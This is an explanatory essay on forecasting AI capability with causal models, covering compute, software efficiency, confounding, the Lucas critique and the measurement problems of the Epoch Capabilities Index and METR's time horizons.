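# Forecasting AI capability with causal models when the causal structure is unknown

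## The parts of a causal forecast of AI capability

A causal forecast of AI capability is a prediction of how able future AI systems will be, based on a model of what makes them able. The forecaster lists the inputs to AI progress (chips, data, researchers, better software), specifies how each input affects the others and the finished systems, and then works out what follows if the inputs grow, stall or change course. Extrapolation, by contrast, continues a past trend without a model of what produces it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extrapolated capability three years ahead and warned that their forecast leaves out "the drivers of the trend". A causal forecast includes the drivers, but nobody is sure which drivers affect which, so most such models rely on assumed connections.

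### What people forecast, and from what

Capability means how well AI systems do intellectual work, and forecasters mostly measure it in one of two ways. A benchmark index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives 174 as the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is maintained by the research group Epoch AI. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

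A causal forecast includes two kinds of computing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Experiment compute is the compute a developer uses to search for better training methods. The final training run takes up less than half of the research compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax (the last two are smaller Chinese companies). The rest went to experiments, to generating artificial training data and to models the companies never released.

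The other inputs are data (the text, code and practice problems that a model learns from), researchers, and software efficiency, which is the capability gained per unit of training compute. Growth in software efficiency, often called "algorithmic progress", has been fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

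Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If new methods double what each operation achieves, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 2 × 10²⁶ effective operations. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, treats this product as the main determinant of what AI can do. The measure is convenient but loses information. Epoch AI acknowledges that it ignores the supply and quality of data, and that it treats all software progress as one dimension, although some improvements are worth more in large training runs than in small ones. Effective compute also doesn't show whether a hundredfold rise came from chips or new methods, which a forecaster who expects the supply of chips to tighten needs to know.

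### A causal model with three variables

A causal model is a set of variables with equations describing how each variable results from others, which can be used to work out the effect of changing any of them. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) formally defines a causal model as background factors from outside the model, variables inside it, a function that determines each inside variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The causal structure is the set of arrows from each direct cause to its effect, and it is specified before the strengths of those effects.

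An AI laboratory spends money on compute, the compute makes its models more capable, and more capable models bring in revenue that can pay for more compute. The large companies roughly follow this pattern. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, and that Anthropic has been securing more compute because demand for its models is growing.

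Drawn as a picture, the three arrows form a circle, and money seems to cause itself. Dates remove the puzzle, because this year's capability pays for next year's chips:

```
money(t)      = g · capability(t − 1) + e₁(t)
compute(t)    = a · money(t) + e₂(t)
capability(t) = b · compute(t) + h · capability(t − 1) + e₃(t)
```

Here t is the year. Each quantity is a base-10 logarithm (for capability, the logarithm of the time horizon), so each coefficient is an elasticity, the percentage change in the effect for a one per cent change in the cause. The equations omit constants. The error terms e₁, e₂ and e₃ include everything else that affects the three variables, such as a generous investor, a delayed shipment of chips or a lucky idea. The term with h represents know-how that carries over from last year's model.

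To illustrate the loop with invented numbers, suppose g and a are 1, and b and h are 0.4. If the laboratory gets ten times its usual compute for one year, its time horizon that year is 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times, what it would have been. The following year, without that one-year boost, the horizon is still about 2.1 times what it would have been. Extra revenue spent on chips and know-how contribute equally to this remaining effect. The effect shrinks each year because the two routes from one year's capability to the next, a·b·g and h, add up to 0.8. If the sum were above 1, the effect would grow. Cunningham and colleagues use related arithmetic in much bigger diagrams, multiplying the elasticities along each loop and adding up the loops.

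### Seeing more compute and giving more compute

P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when an intervention sets X to x from outside the model. To find the second, Pearl replaces the equation that normally produces X with the constant x, leaves every other equation alone, and computes Y from the altered model. In the example, giving a laboratory a set amount of compute means replacing the second equation. Money no longer determines compute that year, but compute still affects capability as before.

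The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose an analyst surveys many laboratories that all follow the equations above, and that last year's capability varies across them as much as everything else that moves their compute. In the survey, a laboratory with ten times the compute of another typically has a time horizon about four times as long. But giving a laboratory ten times the compute multiplies its horizon by only 2.5. The survey's figure is an accurate description of how the laboratories differ, but it includes the effect of their history. Laboratories with a lot of compute tend to be those that had good models last year, which earned them the money for chips and also left them with know-how. On the logarithmic scale, the survey's slope is 0.6, made up of 0.4 for the effect of compute itself and 0.4 × 0.5 for that history, and 10^0.6 is about 4.

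In the extreme case, a hidden common cause produces the whole association between X and Y. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a proof for a model of this kind, in which the hidden cause fixes both X and Y and no arrow joins them. If the hidden cause is a fair coin flip, seeing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, but setting X to 1 leaves the chance of Y = 1 at one half.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Last year's capability is a confounder in the survey. Investor enthusiasm is another, because enthusiastic investors fund both chips and hiring, so compute and headcount rise together.

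A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. For instance, experiment compute raises capability by improving software efficiency. An analyst who compares only laboratories with equal software efficiency will wrongly conclude that experiments are useless, because the comparison holds fixed what experiments improve.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose a model gets onto a list of notable models either because its training run was huge or because its methods were clever. The listed models with small runs will then mostly be those with clever methods, so large compute will appear to go with poor methods, even if compute and methods are unrelated among all models. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) explains that adjusting for a confounder helps to remove bias, whereas adjusting for a collider can introduce it. It is therefore a mistake to control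 for everything that can be measured. Whether to adjust for a variable depends on the direction of the causal arrows around it, which a table of numbers doesn't show.

Feedback is the effect of AI capability on the speed of the research that produces further capability. For example, a model might write and debug the code for experiments, helping its makers find better training methods for its successor. This loop is separate from the one through revenue, and could run even if the laboratory never bought another chip. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three links: a more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort yields a more capable model. Separating the links is useful because each can fail independently. Davidson mostly doubts the middle link, since extra labour may achieve little if every experiment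 has to wait for chips.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A forecaster can know which variables affect which others without knowing how large the effects are. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of how fast software efficiency grows across the whole training process, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year. Over three years, the first compounds to a factor of about 43 and the second to 1,000. This kind of uncertainty is relatively manageable, because better measurements would narrow it, and in the meantime forecasters can run the model with a range of values and report the spread of results.

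Not knowing which causal arrows to draw is worse. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether research labour can substitute for compute in AI research. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so many more AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. The alternative model also accounts for experiments needing more compute as the frontier advances. In that model labour and compute are strong complements, and extra labour achieves little without extra chips. An average of the two results would describe neither case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a similar doubt about a different arrow. Some software improvements help mainly at large scale, so growth in compute may itself have caused much of the progress that others credit to time and new ideas.

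More data of the same sort may not settle such questions, because two different causal models can generate the same probability distribution (*Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, 2020). Suppose that compute and capability are correlated across laboratories. Compute may raise capability, or capable laboratories may attract the money for compute, and with suitable coefficients either structure produces exactly the same correlation. Pearl calls an effect identifiable, given some assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data also imply the same effect. If the effect is not identifiable, data from even a million more laboratories would not determine it, but an experiment or a further defensible assumption might.

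A causal diagram can also omit variables that nobody has thought of. A careful diagram from early 2023 might have included training compute, data, staff and software efficiency. In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and Bogaart and colleagues note that the index has climbed faster since. The 2023 diagram would probably have omitted the computing power a model uses while answering and the supply of problems whose answers a machine can check. The error terms then include the omitted variable's effect, and if that variable affects two others in the diagram, it is a confounder that no one can adjust for.

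The uncertainty band around a published forecast often covers only uncertainty about the coefficients in its causal diagram. Running the diagram ten thousand times with different coefficients gives a spread of outcomes, but every one of them assumes that the diagram is right.

### Why AI is a hard case

Economists and epidemiologists face all of this too, but they usually have more cases to study. Ho and colleagues studied 179 models, but only the record-setters among them are direct evidence about the frontier, and those come from a handful of companies. Epoch AI says it has no great estimate of how much compute each of the five best-resourced frontier developers uses. The few cases are also not independent, because successive models from one company share staff and code, and rivals learn from each other.

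The companies also withhold the most useful numbers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found them most opaque about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. Denain and Wu could calculate their two Chinese figures only because both companies had to publish accounts when they went public. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers, which anyone trying to measure feedback would want. Giving evaluators access to confidential material doesn't fully solve this. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

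Perhaps the deepest problem is that the inputs to AI capability have all grown together. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show staff at the leading laboratories growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a figure of about 4.1-fold a year for the compute budgets of notable models. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that on a base-10 logarithmic scale they climb in straight lines by 0.6 and 0.48 a year, and that capability climbs 1.08 a year. A weight of 1 on each input fits perfectly, but so does a weight of 1.8 on compute and 0 on software, or 0 on compute and 2.25 on software. Past data cannot show which weights are right, but the forecasts differ. If compute stopped growing and software efficiency kept its pace, capability would climb 0.48 a year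 under the first set of weights, not at all under the second, and 1.08 a year under the third.

More years of data would help if the system stayed the same, but it changes every year or two. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern. The three measures on which Epoch AI detected a recent acceleration in capability were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. A coefficient fitted to the years before that change reflects how laboratories used to build models.

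## Deciding whether a forecast needs a causal model

Many useful forecasts need no causal model. People can predict rain from a falling barometer without knowing what air pressure is. But forcing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, and a forecaster couldn't learn that from a record of past readings and weather alone. A correlation only describes how two quantities varied together in one body of data, so a forecaster who relies on it also has to assume that the new case will come about in the same way as the old ones.

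### Three kinds of question

Some forecasts are conditional on AI development continuing as before. An example is a forecast of the longest task the best AI model will complete in two years if laboratories keep buying chips, hiring and experimenting much as they do now. Extrapolating the trend may well be enough here, because whatever produced the trend would still be operating.

Other questions are about what would happen if something changed an input. For example, a government might cap the size of training runs, or an electricity shortage might delay new data centres. The past correlation between compute and capability is then a poor guide because it includes the effects of whatever used to determine compute, as in the hypothetical survey of laboratories above.

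The remaining questions are about cases where the process itself changes, such as when developers find a new training method or hand most of their research to AI systems. In the three-equation model above, a new training method changes b, the effect of compute on capability, so even a perfect estimate of the old b gives the wrong answer.

A question can be about a changed input even when its wording doesn't mention one. "What will AI be able to do in 2030?" is about a changed input, rather than the continuation of a trend, if the forecaster expects compute to grow more slowly before then, as some published forecasts do. The reason for the slowdown also matters. If electricity runs short, compute growth slows for reasons unrelated to how good the models are. If investors withdraw because new models disappoint them, slow compute growth is partly a result of slow capability growth, and treating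 it as an outside change would count the slow capability growth twice.

### Two models that fit the same past

The following illustration uses round numbers, not current estimates. For some years compute has grown fourfold a year and the time horizon has doubled every seven months, which is 2^(12/7), or 3.28-fold, a year. Model T makes the horizon depend on the date. Model C makes it depend on compute. With H for the horizon, K for compute, t for years since the start and base-10 logarithms, the two models are:

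```
T:  log H(t) = log H(0) + 0.516 · t
C:  log H(t) = log H(0) + 0.857 · log(K(t)/K(0))
```

The 0.516 is the logarithm of 3.28, and 0.602 is the logarithm of 4. The exponent in C is 0.516 divided by 0.602. As long as compute grows exactly fourfold a year, log(K(t)/K(0)) equals 0.602 · t, so C becomes T, and both fit the past perfectly.

Suppose compute growth falls to twofold a year for four years. T doesn't depend on compute, so it gives 3.28⁴, or about 116-fold, growth in the horizon. In C, compute grows 2⁴ = 16-fold, so the horizon grows 16^0.857, or about 11-fold. From a starting horizon of 10 hours, T forecasts about 1,160 hours (29 working weeks) and C about 108 hours (less than three working weeks).

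T and C are also the two ends of a range of models. A model that attributes half of the past growth (on the logarithmic scale) to compute and half to the date fits just as well. The table gives the growth in the horizon over four years under all three models.

| Yearly growth of compute | Model T | Half and half | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 116 | 380 | 1,250 |
| Fourfold, as before | 116 | 116 | 116 |
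| Twofold | 116 | 35 | 11 |
| None | 116 | 11 | 1 |

More data from the old period would not help to choose between T and C, because for every AI system in the data, the actual horizon differs from the fitted one by the same amount under both.

The models can be told apart only when compute departs from its trend, and a small departure helps little. Suppose compute grew 3.5-fold in one past year. C would then give 2.93-fold horizon growth for that year and T would give 3.28-fold, a difference of 11%. If the horizons of individual systems typically deviate from the trend by a third or more, that difference would be too small to notice.

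The passing of time doesn't train models, so the date, T, must stand in for other things that grew steadily, such as the number of researchers or the stock of good ideas. A forecaster can extend the trend line without taking a position on compute, but if they extend it through a compute slowdown, they have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that compute has no effect.

A forecaster who is confident that compute will keep growing fourfold can ignore the dispute, since the models give the same forecast in that row of the table. Whether a forecast needs a causal model therefore depends on the conditions it is meant to cover, and a perfect fit to past data isn't enough to decide.

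### Relations that survive a change of policy

Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, worked on this problem in the 1940s, when they hoped to advise governments on postwar planning. *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference* (Bjerkholt, 2010) quotes a 1941 note in which the economist Jakob Marschak distinguished predicting events nobody controls, which he called "meteorological", from estimating what a given policy would do, which he called "engineering". He warned that the two often need numerically different coefficients.

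Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who worked closely with Marschak, showed why in 1943. In his example, consumption depends on income, but income also includes whatever people spend on consumption. In a simplified version with invented numbers, people spend 60 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and consumption and investment have random swings of equal size. In years when income is a dollar higher, consumption is on average 80 cents higher, because random rises in consumption also raise income. An observer should therefore use 0.8 to estimate consumption from income, while a government that sets income by adjusting public spending should use 0.6 to predict how consumption will respond.

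The 0.6 describes how people behave and would still hold under the government's new policy, but the 0.8 would not, because it also depends on the size of the random swings and on how income came about. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records a later discussion that puts this in symbols, with one probability law for the past and another for the future under a new economic regime. The link between the two laws may be a shared parameter rather than the expected value of y for a given x.

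Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change. He took the idea from his teacher Ragnar Frisch and illustrated it with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between accelerator position and top speed. That relation is good enough for driving on the same road, but it fails as soon as some part of the engine changes. The laws of friction and heat are far more autonomous, because each still describes its part of the mechanism when other parts change. Haavelmo thought no mathematical procedure could find such relations, because finding them takes factual knowledge and plausible guesses about how the mechanism works.

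Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, made the same case against a large study of business cycles that had measured hundreds of ups and downs without a theory of what produced them. Koopmans conceded that an observed regularity persists as long as every behaviour behind it does, but assuming that a whole system of behaviours is stable is much riskier than assuming that one of them is. A regularity that nobody has traced to its sources is also "of no help whatever" in judging the effects of a new policy.

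Economists still reason this way about untried policies. Todd and Wolpin (2023) distinguish evaluating an existing programme, where analysts can compare people with and without it, from evaluating one that nobody has tried. Evaluating an untried programme depends on relationships that stay the same when the programme is introduced. A worldwide cap on training compute would count as an untried programme.

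### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that these comparisons were worthless, even if the models forecast the next few quarters well. People's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect, so when the policy changes, their behaviour changes, and so do the coefficients that economists estimated from it. A standard model uses a fixed set of coefficients θ to compute next year's economy from this year's. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule.

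Inflation is the best-known case. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected:

```
output = trend + s · (inflation − expected inflation)
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that s is 0.5 and people have long expected 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who plots the data finds a stable relation between inflation and output, and might recommend permanent 4% inflation. But once sellers expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to trend. The old data don't show this effect because expected inflation hardly changed over the period they cover.

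Lucas writes s as the product of two terms, and the change affects only one of them. The first reflects how easily producers can store goods and how willing people are to work more this year and less next, and there is no obvious reason for inflation policy to alter it. The second, which does change, is the share of an unexpected price rise that sellers attribute to their own market. If surprises in general prices and in the prices of particular goods are equally variable, that share is a half. If the variance of general prices triples, the share falls to a quarter, and output responds half as much to the same surprise.

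The errors can be large. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for investment would raise firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms expect any tax change to be permanent. But governments often intend such credits to be temporary, which gives firms a reason to buy before the credit lapses. Lucas calculated that a credit that is usually absent for five years and then present for one would have about 4.5 times the effect the standard method gives. In an extreme case the ratio was about 7. Lucas expected more realistic assumptions about delays to lower these figures somewhat.

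AI laboratories also plan around what they expect. A laboratory that expects a chip shortage to last six months might postpone its next large training run and otherwise carry on as planned. If it expects a permanent cap, it has reason to move staff and experiments into methods that need less compute. The same cut in compute could therefore have different effects on capability. An exponent like C's 0.857, which comes from years when everyone expected more chips, might fit neither case. The relation between compute and prediction error for a fixed training method probably has more autonomy, because it describes a technical process and not a company's plans, but it covers only one step on the way to a time horizon.

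The Lucas critique applies only to relations that depend on what people expect. Lucas noted that coefficients also drift for other reasons, including technological change, which is probably the larger source of drift in AI. A model of how laboratories respond to incentives might have predicted that they would move staff into software research, but it could hardly have predicted what those staff would invent. Lucas's remedy is also limited, because outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only if those people understand it. Responses to surprise measures, or to rules that governments keep revising, remain hard to forecast with any model.

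### When a trend is good enough

The statistician Galit Shmueli distinguishes between using a statistical model to explain, which means representing the causes correctly, and using it to predict new cases. People often use the same model for both, but a model with a cause missing can predict better. A prediction can miss because the model is wrong on average, because its coefficients were estimated from too little data, or because the outcome is partly random. Leaving out a real cause makes the model more wrong on average, but it can reduce the error from limited data by a larger amount.

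A simple case shows how much this can matter when inputs rise together. Suppose that compute and software efficiency both affect capability, that the correlation between them is 0.99, and that a forecaster has 20 observations. Estimating both effects adds error, because the data barely distinguish them. Dropping software altogether gives better predictions unless its effect is large:

```
drop software if  β · s < σ / √(n · (1 − r²)) = σ / √(20 · 0.0199) ≈ 1.6 · σ
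```

Here β is the true effect of software efficiency, s is the standard deviation of software efficiency, σ is the typical size of the random error, n is the number of observations, and r is the correlation between compute and software efficiency. So even if a one-standard-deviation rise in software efficiency moves capability by one and a half times the typical random error, the forecaster predicts better by leaving software efficiency out. The coefficient on compute then includes much of software's effect, so it is wrong as a causal estimate, but the predictions are still good as long as compute and software efficiency keep rising together.

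A trend can also continue after its causes change, if the changes offset one another. If compute growth slows from fourfold to threefold a year while growth in software efficiency rises from threefold to fourfold, effective compute still grows 12-fold a year. This might happen by luck, or it might happen regularly if laboratories that run short of chips put more effort into software. If it happens regularly, a forecaster who extends the trend will do better than one whose causal model includes the chip shortage but not the laboratories' response.

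Another objection to causal models is that their assumptions may be invented. Before an economist can estimate structural equations, theory has to specify which variables belong in which equation, and Sims (1980) discussed such restrictions under the heading "Incredible identification". *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?* (Leamer 1985) describes work by Sims on money and income as a challenge to the view that causal conclusions need a model and prior ideas about the direction of causation. Although that challenge doesn't help anyone choose between T and C, which fit the same data equally well, it is a fair warning against assuming that the causal relationships drawn in a diagram are known to be true.

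Lucas criticized the big economic models but accepted that they forecast well over short periods. He attributed this partly to a practice that textbooks didn't recommend. When an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, forecasters shifted it by the average miss. Refitting an AI trend to the last year or two of data works in a similar way. It follows slow changes without anyone having to understand them. But the corrections accumulate over long periods, so a good record one quarter ahead is no evidence about the forecast ten years ahead.

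The case for extrapolating trends in AI is strongest for tasks that systems already have some ability to do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for these tasks, but a poor one for tasks that AI can't yet do at all. In one of its examples, the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated experts' estimates of the previous 20 years' progress in 2012 and put human-level AI a century or more away. In another, a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil picked these cases to make a point, so they don't establish how often trends fail, and comparing the accuracy of trends and causal models requires scored forecasts. The cases do illustrate how extrapolation can fail when a score has stayed near zero, because there is no slope to extend.

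### Listing what has to stay the same

Before using a correlation or a trend, a forecaster can write down what has to stay the same for it to hold, and then ask of each item whether the forecast period keeps it so. For a forecast that extends the time-horizon trend by two years, the list might begin like this:

1. Compute for training and for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate.
2. Software efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate.
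3. Developers go on using compute in much the same way, with no new method that changes what a given amount buys.
4. AI systems speed up research by no more than the recent trend already includes.
5. The test tasks still measure the same ability when they are several times longer.

Each item needs a reason to expect it to last, and "it has held so far" is a weak one. For compute, the reason might be signed contracts for chips and power, which also indicate roughly when that reason stops applying. It also helps to combine the odds. If each of the five has a 90% chance of lasting two years, and they fail independently, the chance that all five last is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over six years at the same rate, it is about 21%.

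A failed item doesn't always spoil the forecast. Two failures may offset each other, as with chips and software above, or the item may matter too little to change the answer. The forecaster can check by calculating the result twice, once as if the changed input had no effect (T) and once as if it accounted for all the past growth (C). Take the earlier example, where the horizon is 10 hours now and compute growth has slowed to twofold a year. In four years, T gives a horizon of 1,160 hours and C gives 108. If the question is whether AI will complete 100-hour tasks by then, the answer is yes either way, though only just under C, so the trend is enough. For 500-hour tasks, the answer is yes under T but no under C, so the forecaster needs an estimate of how much compute itself contributes, though not a causal model of the whole industry.

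## Choosing the variables and measuring them

To estimate how much compute contributes to capability, a forecaster needs data on both, but the available data often measure something slightly different from what their names suggest. Suppose a capability score rises partly because its makers added tests that suit the newest models. Anyone who fits a causal model to that score will attribute the extra rise to compute, or to whatever else was growing at the time, and changing the arrows in the causal graph won't correct the error.

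### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. At first almost every model scores near zero, and a few years later almost every model scores near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

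```
score(m, b) = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )      where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a steeper slope, the same difference in capability makes a larger difference to the score.

Models tested on two benchmarks link them. Suppose all slopes are 1. On an old benchmark, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 88%, so Q is two units above P. On a harder benchmark, Q scores 12% and model R scores 50%, so R is two units above Q. R is therefore four units above P, although P and R were never tested on the same benchmark.

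Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that brought predicted scores closest to real ones. The data don't determine where zero is or how big a unit is. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by convention, giving a commonsense-reasoning test called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 came out at 2.65 on that scale, but the published index uses different units, and Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The record of 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2, is above GPT-5 by 1.2 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It doesn't mean 16% more capable than GPT-5, because the zero point is arbitrary.

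Using the index also means assuming that one number can describe a model. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. A forecaster interested in AI doing software research would want the software scores. But a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

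### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the set of 228 software tasks that METR used until this year. Professionals typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve for each system:

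```
log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t
```

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 7 and β is 1, the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same system's 80% horizon is 49 minutes.

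A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks can differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is measured by how long the task takes people with little background in the project, comparable to new hires, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

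In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with a new set that includes longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks, and the newest models failed few tasks in the old set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that one task more or less might have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. Estimates for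 the newest models are also more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20% and older models' horizons fell by less.

Longer tasks help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. Faisal points out that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

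The other difficulty is measuring work that a machine can't mark. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own researchers to use, and staff judged the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to establish a trend. This makes automated AI research harder to forecast, because the research also needs judgement and the long series covers only checkable work.

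How much these errors hurt a causal model depends on whether they change with task length. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time and the estimated elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute would still be right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have found stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and bias the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

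Changing the tasks can affect the measurements more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied yearly growth from tenfold to 17-fold.

### One series on three scales

Suppose the best model's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every year, and that β in METR's equation is 1. The table shows the same models on three scales.

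| Year | Horizon in hours | Doublings since the start | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 98% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, is steady when measured in doublings, and slows when measured in success rates. If compute also doubled every year, an analyst could report increasing, constant or diminishing returns to each doubling of compute, depending on the measure used. All three measures rank the models in the same order, so a score that only ranks models gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

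Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, so Opus 4.6 gained about seven hours in two and a half months. If each hour counted as the same amount of progress, that one version update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which I doubt anyone believes.

Logarithms give a more sensible scale, but equal steps on it aren't equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A causal model of log horizons would therefore overstate the effect of whichever inputs grew while AI systems were crossing that range. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting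 it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published figures, so METR's series may be a good measure of ability but not quite a measure of time.

The distances between scores on the Epoch index depend on the choice of σ, and a different S-shaped curve would stretch some of them. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is perfect). Each additional unit on the index corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long. So linear growth on the index and exponential growth in the time horizon are largely the same finding.

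Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizon before testing for acceleration, so its finding that progress has sped up since reasoning models arrived depends on that scale. New mathematics and programming benchmarks that suit reasoning models appeared at about the same time, which may explain part of the acceleration. A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by predicting an event whose outcome doesn't depend on the scale, such as a model completing half of a fixed set of 100-hour tasks by a given date.

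### Software efficiency is a remainder

Nobody observes software efficiency directly. Suppose a new model used 10²⁵ operations in training, and that 2023 methods would have needed 10²⁷ to reach the same score. Its software efficiency relative to 2023 is then 100:

```
log(software efficiency) = log(compute old methods would need) − log(compute used)
```

Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that growth in capital and labour can't account for.

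The factor of 100 includes better training methods, better data, and post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or problem-solver. If the new model reasons for longer before it answers, the factor includes that too. It also includes errors in both terms. Nobody ran the 2023 methods with 10²⁷ operations, so the first term is an extrapolation. An error in the second term changes the factor in the opposite direction. If the developer used twice the estimated compute, the true factor is 50. Across many models, such errors make compute and software efficiency seem to move in opposite directions even if they are unrelated.

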